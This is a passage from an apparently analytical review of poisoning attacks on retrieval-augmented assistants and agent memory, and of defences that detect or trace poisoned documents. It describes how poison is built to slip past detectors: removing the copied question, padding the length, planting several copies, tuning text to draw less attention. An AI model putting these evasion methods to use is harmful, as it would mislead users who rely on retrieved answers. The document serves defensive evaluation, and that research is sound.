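| Residual influence | Value with the defence off and on, and an interval for the change | 43 → 31 points; fall of 12 (4 to 22) |
| Scoring | Exact rule, a second rule on the same answers, uncertain labels, human check | Judged endorsement 35% → 11% when poisoned, with 9 and 10 answers uncertain; clean runs not given |
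| Correct answers | Rate in all four runs | Unresolved on clean questions; not given for poisoned runs with the defence |
| Refusals | Rate in all four runs, with evasive answers separate | Not given |
| Questions counted | Rule for including them, and the number excluded | All 100 |
| Defence | Original or adapted, with its settings | Adapted |
| Attacker | Whether he knew the defence and designed the poison against it | Standard PoisonedRAG, not designed against TrustRAG |

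## Which document, memory or message caused the bad answer?

Residual influence is an average over many questions, but an operator often needs to explain a single bad answer. Suppose the assistant has told a resident to ring Pike, and its log lists the five wiki pages that were in its context. The operator then has to work out which of them to delete.

In a causal test, the tester changes the context, asks the model the same question again and compares the answers. Removing a page shows what the model would have answered without it, which its attention weights do not show directly.

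### Removing the poison, then keeping one piece

Dahal and Xiong ran such tests on the PoisonedRAG answers from their four-run comparison. They call an answer newly induced if it is target-positive on poisoned documents but not on clean ones. They deleted the poisoned passages from the context, kept the rest in order, fetched no replacements and generated the answer again. If the target disappeared, the answer had depended on the poison. They then kept one poisoned passage at a time to see whether any one was enough to produce the target. The table gives counts for 100 questions per column, scored by string matching.

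| | HotpotQA, one poisoned passage | HotpotQA, five | Natural Questions, one | Natural Questions, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-positive answers | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| Newly induced answers | 46 | 79 | 62 | 90 |
| Newly induced and dependent on the poison | 45 | 74 | 60 | 87 |
| Target-positive, and one poisoned passage is enough | 57 | 96 | 60 | 91 |

On Natural Questions with five poisoned passages, 87 of the 90 newly induced answers depended on the poison, and a single poisoned passage was enough in 91 of the 92 target-positive cases. The other four probably help the attack mostly by pushing unpoisoned text out of the context. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, also with five poisoned passages, one was enough in all 95 target-positive cases.

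The HotpotQA column for five passages is harder to interpret. For 17 of its 96 target-positive answers, the model also gave the target answer when it had clean documents, so reproducing the target with one poisoned passage is weak evidence that the passage caused it. Poisoned passages also filled all five places in the context, so deleting them left the model with no documents. The deletion test therefore compared poisoned documents with no documents, not with clean ones.

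Deleting even a harmless passage can change an answer, as it did with Llama 2 7B in the jamming tests. A removal test therefore needs a control in which the tester deletes a passage that nobody suspects.

### Either page, or only both

An operator who doesn't know which pages are poisoned would naturally delete one page at a time. Whether this works depends on how the pages combine. In the table, "yes" means the assistant gives out Pike's number.

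| Pages A and B | Neither present | Only A | Only B | Both | Deleting one at a time implicates | Keeping one at a time implicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is harmful | No | Yes | No | Yes | A | A |
| Either is enough | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither | Both |
| Only the pair is harmful | No | No | No | Yes | Both | Neither |

If the plumber plants two pages with his number, deleting only one of them doesn't change the answer, so neither page appears to be the cause. The five similar texts in PoisonedRAG probably often have the same effect.

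Two pages may be harmful only in combination. Suppose an honest page tells residents to ring the firm named on the lobby notice, and the plumber adds a page claiming that the notice names Pike. Deleting either page stops the bad answer, so a removal test identifies both as causes, and somebody still has to check which one is false.

Dahal and Xiong built a probe for this case, which they call split knowledge. Each injected passage was meant to produce the target only when combined with an honest passage already in the corpus. They ran 311 HotpotQA candidates with both passages, with each one alone and with neither, leaving the other retrieved passages in place. The target appeared in 27 of the 311 runs with both. Only 7 of these were strict cases, meaning the target appeared in none of the other three contexts. In 17 of the 27, the injected passage alone was enough. Llama 3.1 70B produced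 no strict cases.

I wouldn't conclude from this that combined attacks are rarely dangerous. The retriever returned both passages for only 149 of the 311 candidates, which means many of the attacks could not have worked. In the *MemPoison* benchmark, notes that each look harmless succeeded in combination about half the time without a defence.

*MemPoison* also puts numbers on these interactions. Let $r$ be the response with all the retrieved memories, $r_{-i}$ the response without memory $i$, $r_{-ij}$ the response without both $i$ and $j$, and $d$ a measure of how far two responses differ. Then

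$$\Delta_i = d(r, r_{-i}), \qquad \Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - d(r, r_{-ij}).$$

To connect this with the table, let $d$ be 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't.

| Pages A and B | $\Delta_A$ | $\Delta_B$ | Change when both go | $\Omega_{AB}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is harmful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Only the pair is harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

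A negative $\Omega$ thus indicates that the items duplicate each other, and a positive one that they depend on each other. The paper argues that combined attacks require tests on pairs because each record may look harmless on its own. That is a good reason not to rely on tests that keep one record at a time. Deleting one record at a time does reveal these attacks, since removing any necessary fragment stops them, but it misses duplicates.

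In the benchmark, $\Delta_i$ for dormant records averaged 0.242 higher under the triggering request than under an ordinary one, so these records mattered much more once the trigger appeared.

When the researchers removed the planted records, the answer went from poisoned to clean in 95.7% of cases for direct records, 88.9% for combined ones and 92.2% for dormant ones. The researchers specified which records to remove, so these percentages don't measure detection. For combined attacks, $\Omega$ averaged 0.176. Averaging can hide duplicates, because their negative values cancel positive ones.

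Searching with the decomposition also takes more computation as the number of retrieved memories grows. Five memories form 10 pairs and twenty form 190. If three memories contain the same falsehood, deleting any two would still leave at least one copy.

### Finding the culprit without being told

After a user reports a wrong answer, RAGForensics (2025) prompts a language model to check texts from the corpus against that answer. Much the same group later proposed RAGOrigin. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAGForensics relies on an obvious match between the poisoned text and the answer, and fails when the attacker disguises the link.

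RAGOrigin also needs the question and the wrong answer, but not access to the internals of the retriever or the model. It ranks the corpus by similarity to the question, splits the ranking into blocks of k texts, and generates an answer from each block until enough blocks no longer produce the wrong answer. Searching beyond the original top k can reveal extra copies of a poisoned text that would move into the top k if the operator deleted only the retrieved ones. Because each block is tested separately, duplicates in one block can't mask the effect of those in another.

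Each text in the blocks searched then gets a score, the average of three normalised measures:

- its similarity to the question in the retriever's vectors
- how closely its content matches the question
- how much it moves the model towards the wrong answer

A clustering step splits the scores into poisoned and clean, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks, three of them designed to evade it, on seven datasets with up to 16.7 million texts. They report high accuracy, few false positives and little overhead. Only one of the method's three measures is causal, though, and an unpoisoned page on the right subject should score high on the other two. The method also assumes that poisoning caused the reported error. If the building changed contractors and nobody updated the wiki, the old page would rank high, match the question and produce the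 wrong number, just as a poisoned page would.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which checks the retrieved documents before the model answers, so no one has to report a bad answer first. TRACE uses gradients to compute how strongly each token in a document affects the probability that the model begins to give an answer, so the operator must have the model's weights. It collects phrases that stand out in several documents, then repeats the calculation with each phrase as the predicted output. If the same influential tokens recur across documents, it raises an alarm.

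The alarm applies to the whole retrieved set and doesn't identify a document, but it comes with suspicious words. These included part of the attacker's answer in about 90% of cases on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and in over 70% on HotpotQA. An operator could search the documents for those words.

For TRACE, Chen and colleagues report detection rates above 90% for nearly all models and false-positive rates below 10%, but these figures come from different settings. At their balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned sets and flagged 13% of clean ones, averaged over three models. On 17 clean sets in which at least three documents supported the right answer, the false-positive rate was 39%. TRACE might well flag a wiki that lists the contractor's number on three pages. Because TRACE relies on repetition, it should miss most attacks that plant a single document, such as AuthChain and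 DenialRAG; the tests used five poisoned documents per question.

The leave-one-out filter of Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, one of three works with that name, is closest to the removal test. It generates an answer from all k retrieved documents, then one without each document, and scores document $i$ by

$$A_i = (1-s_i) + 0.5\,\max(0, \Delta H_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without document $i$, and $\Delta H_i$ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when that document is removed. The filter drops the document with the highest score. With five documents, this takes six model calls instead of one.

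Kumar and colleagues report no successful attacks on Natural Questions with the filter on. But their attacks succeeded on only 3–10% of queries without a defence, and each condition had between 33 and 190 queries open to attack. Zero successes in 33 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 9%, and zero in 190 with about 1.6%. They used one random seed per condition and their own rewritten passages, which are probably weaker than PoisonedRAG's.

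The score can't reliably separate a poisoned document from a valuable one. If only one page gives Hale's number, deleting it changes the answer a lot, so $1-s_i$ is large. Kumar and colleagues argue that removing poison makes a model less uncertain and removing a good source doesn't, but they haven't tested the two terms separately. In the worst case they report, the filter removed about one in seven of the right passages, which lowered the share of queries with the right passage in the top five from 31.8% to 27.4%.

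The paper also acknowledges that the filter cannot detect the poisoning when several poisoned documents agree, as the truth table predicts. The proposed remedy is to remove the highest-scoring document and repeat the test on the rest. This has no measured results yet, and if the duplicates all score zero in the first round, their scores give no good reason to remove one of them first.

| Method | What it needs | What it points to | Detection | False positives | Extra cost |
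|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics, rerun by Chen and colleagues | The reported wrong answer | Documents | 85–99% | Not compared | 5–17 seconds per question |
| RAGOrigin | The reported wrong answer | Documents | Reported as high | Reported as low | Reported as slight |
| TRACE | The model's gradients | The retrieved set and a suspected answer | 88% (balanced setting) | 13%; 39% when clean documents agree | 1–9 seconds per question |
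| RAGuard (Kumar and colleagues) | Token probabilities | One document | No attack succeeded in small tests | Up to a seventh of right passages lost | Five more model calls for five documents |

The rows don't support a ranking of the methods. In the direct comparison by Chen and colleagues, TRACE detected at least as many attacks as RAGForensics in every test and took less time. But they ran TRACE at its most sensitive setting and didn't compare false-positive rates. The detection rates also seem to count questions rather than documents, so they don't show how well RAGForensics identifies poisoned texts, which is its purpose.

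### Rerunning an agent without one memory

The item that caused a failure may have entered an agent's memory weeks earlier. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies three agents that write financial or health reports from a shared memory store. The attacker uploads one document written in the style of a company policy, which leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the rules forbid.

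Their Counterfactual Composition Testing runs the agents three times and checks whether the violation recurs in most of the runs. If it does, the test deletes the most frequently retrieved entry, runs the agents three more times, restores the entry and moves on to the next. It identifies the first entry whose deletion stops the violation as the cause. Unlike in Dahal and Xiong's removal test, the next-ranked entry takes the deleted entry's place, and it could also be poisoned.

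The method identified the planted document in 21 of 24 scenarios, which is the 87.5% reported in the abstract. Ahad and colleagues excluded a 25th scenario because the violation didn't recur; counting it as a miss lowers the rate to 84%. The 95% interval for 21 of 24 is about 69% to 96%, but this is too narrow because the scenarios reuse just eight planted documents and so aren't independent.

The reported result also comes from the last of six rounds. Between rounds, the researchers changed the number of trials and replaced a planted document. The rate on all 25 scenarios ranged from 76% to 84% across the rounds. The researchers say only the last round met all their criteria, but their table shows that the second, third and fourth rounds also met the targets for detection and false alarms.

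The claim of zero false alarms rests on only 14 benign scenarios, so the true rate could still be around 20%. The test is also easy, because if the agents commit no violation, the procedure stops at its first step and can't attribute anything to a memory. A harder test would use violations that come from the model's own tendencies and check whether the method wrongly attributes them to a memory.

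In the three remaining failures, one model kept writing patient identifiers after the planted document was deleted. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the store, where the agents save their outputs after each session. Deleting the document was not enough because outputs it had influenced were still in the store.

The number of runs needed to find the planted document depends on where it comes in the search order. The store held 90 ordinary documents and one planted one, so the search could take from 6 to 276 runs of the whole system. Each of the three agents retrieves only three entries, so at most nine can be in use at once. An operator with good logs could test those nine in at most 30 runs.

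Ahad and colleagues compare their method with RAGForensics, which identified none of the planted documents. They attribute this to the documents passing every content classifier. But RAGForensics matches texts to a reported answer and doesn't screen for harmful content, so the failure may be due more to how they adapted it.

The paper's broader claim is that investigators will wrongly blame the model for a memory attack. One of the three attribution methods it tested did so in all 64 failures, which is the result given in the abstract. Another attributed 32 failures to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classed all 64 as ambiguous. The methods come from a study of which agent made a mistake and when, which is a different question.

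The paper also offers a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a badly trained model. This holds at most for audits that leave the memory unchanged. Running the same model with an empty memory would tell the two apart, because only the badly trained model would keep breaking the rules. In 59 of 65 cases, the main model's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. A citation doesn't prove that the document caused the bad answer, but it makes that document an obvious first entry for an operator to delete.

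### Following a message back to its source

Deletion is harder to apply to messages between agents, because an agent that receives nothing may simply stop. A tester can instead replace the suspect message with one that the same sender writes from clean documents. (MESA's link-by-link corruption estimates which links matter in general, not which message caused a particular mistake.)

Suppose the lookup agent reads the plumber's page and sends his number to the booking agent, which calls him. Replacing the message would prevent the call, and so would deleting the page before the lookup. The message and the page are both causes, but correcting the message fixes only one booking, because the page would mislead the lookup agent again the next day. The operator therefore has to repeat the test one step earlier each time, until they reach an item that didn't get the false number from another item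 in the system. They also have to test separately any notes that the agents saved along the way.

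## When do good detection results fail to carry over?

Many of the defences described so far give each passage, or each retrieved set, a suspicion score and act on anything above a threshold. Such a detector can do well in a published test but miss most of the poison in the next one if the new poison is worded differently, fills more of the context, or was written by someone who knows how the detector works.

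### A good ranking and a bad threshold

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. An operator has to choose a threshold to use the detector, but AUROC doesn't measure how well it performs at any particular threshold.

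In this invented example, the operator of the residents' assistant tries a detector on five clean wiki pages and four of the plumber's pages. A threshold of 0.50 separates the two groups perfectly. The plumber then rewrites his pages.

| Pages | Scores | Flagged at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.30 | 0 of 5 |
| Poisoned, first version | 0.85, 0.91, 0.96, 0.98 | 4 of 4 |
| Poisoned, rewritten | 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 | 1 of 4 |

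The four rewritten pages and five clean pages form 20 pairs, and the rewritten page has the higher score in 19 of them. The AUROC is therefore 19/20 = 0.95, yet the detector misses three of the four rewritten pages. A threshold of 0.32 would catch three without a false alarm, and 0.15 would catch all four but also flag a clean page. The operator can't work out either threshold in advance, because the plumber hasn't written the new pages yet.

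A detector's false-positive rate matters as much as its miss rate because most pages are clean. If one retrieved page in 1,000 is poisoned and the detector has a false-positive rate of 5%, it flags about 50 clean pages for every poisoned one it catches.

### Poison that contains the question

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) argues that many detection results mainly reflect how researchers built the poison. PoisonedRAG puts a copy of the question at the front of each poisoned passage. Ordinary pages rarely contain a user's whole question, so a detector can score well just by checking for the copy.

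One survey covered 21 published evaluations of defences. In eight, the poison verifiably contained the target question word for word. These eight include RAG Security Bench and the evaluations of TrustRAG, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, so those results may not hold for poison without the question. RobustRAG's certificate is unaffected because it covers any text the attacker could write. Of the other 13 evaluations, five used poison that stood out by its length or repetition, two used other constructions without the question, and six gave too little information to tell. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses.

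To measure the effect, Kumar and Sahaym took the passages released with PoisonedRAG for Natural Questions and deleted only the question from each. The retriever still returned 93% of the edited passages. Kumar and Sahaym compared several defences on the original and edited passages.

- RAGuard, by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), is unrelated to the leave-one-out filter of the same name. It flags a passage if one half is much more surprising to a language model than the other, or if its similarity to the query is unusual.
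- RAGDefender, which Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) present in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, estimates how many retrieved passages are poisoned from the way they cluster and the terms they share. It then removes that many, choosing those most similar to each other.
- ReliabilityRAG, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), looks for contradictions between passages and keeps the largest set that has none.

Each cell gives the share of poison missed, then the share of clean passages wrongly flagged.

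| Defence | Poison with the question | Poison without it |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 19.1% / 6.5% | 76.3% / 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, clustering step only | 0.0% / 14.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | 17.2% / 11.7% |
| Contradiction filter modelled on ReliabilityRAG | 93.5% / 45.8% | 86.6% / 38.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% |
| Plain search for the question | 0.0% / 2.5% | 88.2% / 2.3% |

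RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, which means it got worse at ranking poisoned passages above clean ones, and a new threshold would not fix that. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean passages, it missed 21.6% of the poisoned passages with the question and 79.6% without it.

The method in the last row only checks whether a passage contains the question, so it isn't a serious defence. But it did better on the standard poison than RAGuard or RAGDefender. Near-perfect detection of such poison is therefore weak evidence that a detector can do more than this check.

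The contradiction filter did badly on both versions. Typically, five of the ten candidate passages in this test were poisoned, and five passages that agree on a false answer can easily form the largest set without contradictions.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost less because they look for passages that resemble each other, and the five poisoned passages for each question still do. But this similarity also comes from how PoisonedRAG works, and an attack that uses one document per question doesn't produce it.

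A defence can also remove nearly all the poison and still leave the model with no documents to use. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five passages for each question. When the poisoned passages included the question, all five passages were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with no documents for 84. It removed 99% of the poison, but most questions had no clean passage among the five for it to distinguish from the poison. When the poisoned passages did not include the question, the top five contained an average of 2.4 poisoned passages instead of 4.8, and TrustRAG removed 85% of them.

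### Poison that is too short

The second giveaway is length. In a corpus of medical abstracts, the poison that Kumar and Sahaym generated was so much shorter than the clean documents that word count alone separated the two perfectly. They trained their own detector, then added three kinds of filler to the poison to match the length of the clean documents.

| Medical poison | AUROC | Missed at the detector's own threshold | Missed with 5% of clean passages flagged |
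|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Filled out with clean sentences | 0.880 | 98.3% | 57.0% |
| Filled out with the same words, shuffled | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
| Filled out with made-up words | 0.999 | 96.8% | 0.0% |

In the last row, the detector ranks passages almost perfectly, and a different threshold would catch every poisoned passage, but at its own threshold it misses 97% of them. It had learned to associate poison with short passages, so the extra length lowered the poisoned passages' scores. In a separate comparison with shuffled filler, retraining the detector without document length cut its miss rate from 98.8% to 2.6%.

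This is an extreme case, and much of the failure comes from one particular model, because a set of decision trees trained on the same features missed none of the lengthened poison. But TrustRAG's clustering step also failed to carry over. It missed none of the original medical poison but 82.7% of the poison with shuffled filler.

Results for two other detectors show why such a test needs more than one filler. The perplexity filter missed 36% of the poison and RAGuard missed 52% when clean sentences were added, but both caught all of it when the filler was shuffled words. Fluent filler had diluted the signs both detectors rely on, while the added length had little effect. Kumar and Sahaym had led an earlier draft of the study with the perplexity result, but withdrew that result after running the second filler.

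If only the threshold is wrong, an operator can partly fix the detector by resetting the threshold. Setting it from the scores of clean passages cut the miss rate for the second row from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false-positive rate by about 1.5 points. With both the question and the length difference removed, the AUROC was 0.503, which is about the same as random ranking, so no threshold would help.

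### Four corpora and forty wrong predictions

Kumar and Sahaym propose computing two numbers before running a defence: the share of the poison that contains its target question, and the share whose length is within the normal range for the corpus. They claim that these numbers predict which benchmarks will produce near-perfect detection.

The evidence is thin because it comes from four corpora. The predicted direction was wrong for 40 of 90 individual combinations of corpus, attack and defence. The two numbers are a reasonable warning that a benchmark may be too easy, but they don't predict which defence will fail on it.

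The tests are also small, with 40 evaluation questions per corpus, 21,000 to 34,000 documents, one retriever and no reranker. Most of the poison is regenerated text that follows published templates. The researchers rewrote seven defences and also ran the original code for only two, TrustRAG and RAGDefender. Errors in such rewrites can badly distort the results. An earlier version of one detector, DRS, flagged 94.5% of clean medical passages, which fell to 3.5% after they corrected a calibration error.

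The experiment that deletes the question from the Natural Questions passages is the most convincing, because it uses text written by the attack's designers and changes only one thing. Even in this experiment, RAGuard's figures come from a reimplementation, because Cheng and colleagues released no code. The study dates from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it.

### One poisoned passage or five

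A detector can also fail when the attacker keeps the same wording but plants more of it. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that use only the retrieval scores of the top five passages. One measures the gap between scores and another their spread. When a set looks abnormal, the system abstains. The researchers set each threshold on 500 clean queries to give a false-positive rate of about 1%, then counted how many target-positive answers each detector would have stopped.

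| Dataset and detector | One poisoned passage | Five poisoned passages |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gap | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| HotpotQA, spread | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions, gap | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| Natural Questions, spread | 36 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

Suppose four honest boiler pages have retrieval scores between 0.76 and 0.82, and the plumber's page stands out at 1.30. If he instead plants five pages that score between 1.26 and 1.30, their scores are as close together as those in an honest set. On HotpotQA, the poison filled all five places for every question, so there were no honest pages to compare it with.

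The AUROC of both detectors fell from 0.999 with one poisoned passage to 0.46 with five, so moving the threshold can't fix this failure, unlike the one with made-up words. Even at a false-positive rate of about 20%, none of the six detectors tested on HotpotQA stopped more than 4 of the 96 answers. Detection also collapsed with Mistral 7B as the answering model, and when the researchers encoded all passages at the same length.

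A third detector, which uses the lowest score in the set, had an AUROC of 0.000 with five poisoned passages, meaning that it ranked clean sets as more suspicious than poisoned ones almost every time. Reversing its rule would have separated the two almost perfectly, but Dahal and Xiong kept the original rule because choosing the direction after seeing the attack would tune the detector to that attack.

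TrustRAG's clustering step has the opposite weakness, since it needs several similar poisoned passages to work. RAGDefender also relies on similarity. Kim and colleagues report that it cut the attack success rate against Gemini on Natural Questions from 89% to 2% when poisoned passages outnumbered clean ones four to one. The method assumes that the retriever returns at least one clean passage, which wasn't true in the five-passage test on HotpotQA. Its published formula for questions with a single-passage answer never estimates zero poisoned passages, so the filter should discard something even from a clean set.

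Running both kinds of detector would raise the false-positive rate, and an attacker might still find an intermediate number of passages that neither detects well. A test with a single poison budget can't show this.

### An attacker who knows the filter

The attacks so far were not designed to evade the detectors. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to get past it, much as *MemoryDojo* rewrote its poison to suit each memory system.

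*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) presents both a filter and attacks meant to beat it. The filter uses attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. If one poisoned passage among ten determines the answer, it will usually receive a disproportionate share of the attention. The filter computes each passage's share and, if the shares vary too much, removes the passage with the highest.

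The filter worked well against existing attacks. On one dataset with Llama 2, a planted instruction succeeded in 88.2% of cases without a defence, and in at most 5% with the filter. When there was no attack, the filter lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on average. It removed at least one passage from 24% of clean sets, which Choudhary and colleagues accept because the remaining passages usually contain the answer too. Such a removal would be a problem for the boiler question if only one page lists the contractor's number, because that page would attract most of the attention and the filter might remove it.

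The adaptive attacks adjusted the poisoned passage to attract less attention while still producing the false answer. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and dataset, they succeeded in 10–35% of cases, with a mean of 22%.

Choudhary and colleagues reply that the filter still reduces the harm, because these rates are lower than without a defence. Their figures don't support this comparison. Some rates were higher with the filter on: with Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, one adaptive attack succeeded in 35% of cases despite the filter, while five ordinary attacks succeeded in 5–25% of cases with no defence. But they tested the adaptive attacks on only 20 questions per dataset, so 35% is seven successes, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 57%. They also favoured questions on which earlier attacks had already worked. The undefended success rate on those questions would be far higher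 than on the full sets of 100, so the filter may help more than the comparison suggests. A fair comparison would need the undefended rate on the same 20 questions.

They also reply that the adaptive attack took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours per question, roughly a thousand times as long as PoisonedRAG, and that it requires the model's internals and the exact clean passages that the system will retrieve. The running time is a good reason to doubt that anyone would attack thousands of questions this way, but it matters much less for one valuable question. The plumber needs to prepare his page only once, and residents will ask about the boiler for years.

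The access requirement is the stronger objection. An attacker who can't see the other passages can't measure how much attention their own will attract, and a page tuned to one set of passages may fail when the wiki changes. But many operators use open models and public sources, so an attacker could build a close copy of the system. These are also the first attacks on this filter, and later ones may well take less effort.

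### Poison tuned to a different detector

Kumar and Sahaym also tested their detector against an adaptive attacker, who could learn whether it had admitted a document and revise the document up to a fixed number of times. They then tried the finished documents, unchanged, on other defences. The table gives rates for ordinary poison, then for these tuned documents.

| Defence | Poison missed | Clean passages flagged | Poison that reached the model |
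|---|---|---|---|
| Their own detector | 3% → 98% | 1% → 2% | 3% → 85% |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 16% → 90% | 12% → 12% | 16% → 78% |
| RAGDefender | 0% → 37% | 4% → 24% | 0% → 32% |
| TrustRAG, clustering step only | 0% → 7% | 20% → 49% | 0% → 6% |
| Contradiction filter modelled on ReliabilityRAG | 91% → 69% | 47% → 35% | 90% → 60% |

Only the test in the first row is truly adaptive. In the others the attacker knew nothing about the defence, so an attack designed for RAGDefender or TrustRAG would probably do better. TrustRAG got its 7% with a clustering step that also discarded almost half of the clean passages. The contradiction filter caught more of the tuned poison than of the ordinary kind, but this is weak evidence in its favour because it missed nearly all of the ordinary poison.

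The tuning may not be the only cause of the increases. Kumar and Sahaym describe the ordinary poison in this test as the version without the question. But RAGuard missed 16% of it, which is close to the 19% it missed when the poison contained the question and far from the 76% it missed when the poison did not. Most of the other defences show the same pattern. If the ordinary poison did contain the question, leaving the question out could account for much of the rise in RAGuard's miss rate to 90%.

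### What a fair adaptive test requires

The attacker should know the defence being tested, including its threshold, and tune the poison against that specific defence. Kumar and Sahaym add that an evasion should count only if, after the changes, the retriever still returns the document, the document still contains the false claim, and the filter lets it through. When they removed both giveaways from the medical poison, the retriever returned only 18% of the poisoned documents, and their detector missed all of those.

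The test should also count target-positive answers on the same questions with the defence off and on. The testers should choose these questions without regard to which attacks worked before, and keep them separate from any questions used to set the threshold. Otherwise these questions will have the same problem as the 20 in the attention test.

If the defence's designers respond to the attack by lowering the threshold, the test has to measure false positives and clean accuracy again at the new setting, because a filter that discards nearly everything will defeat any attacker. The test should also cover a range of poison budgets, at least from one passage to a full context. The report should state how many queries and how much computing time the attacker used, because an attack that fails after ten minutes of tuning is much weaker evidence of safety than one that fails after five hours.
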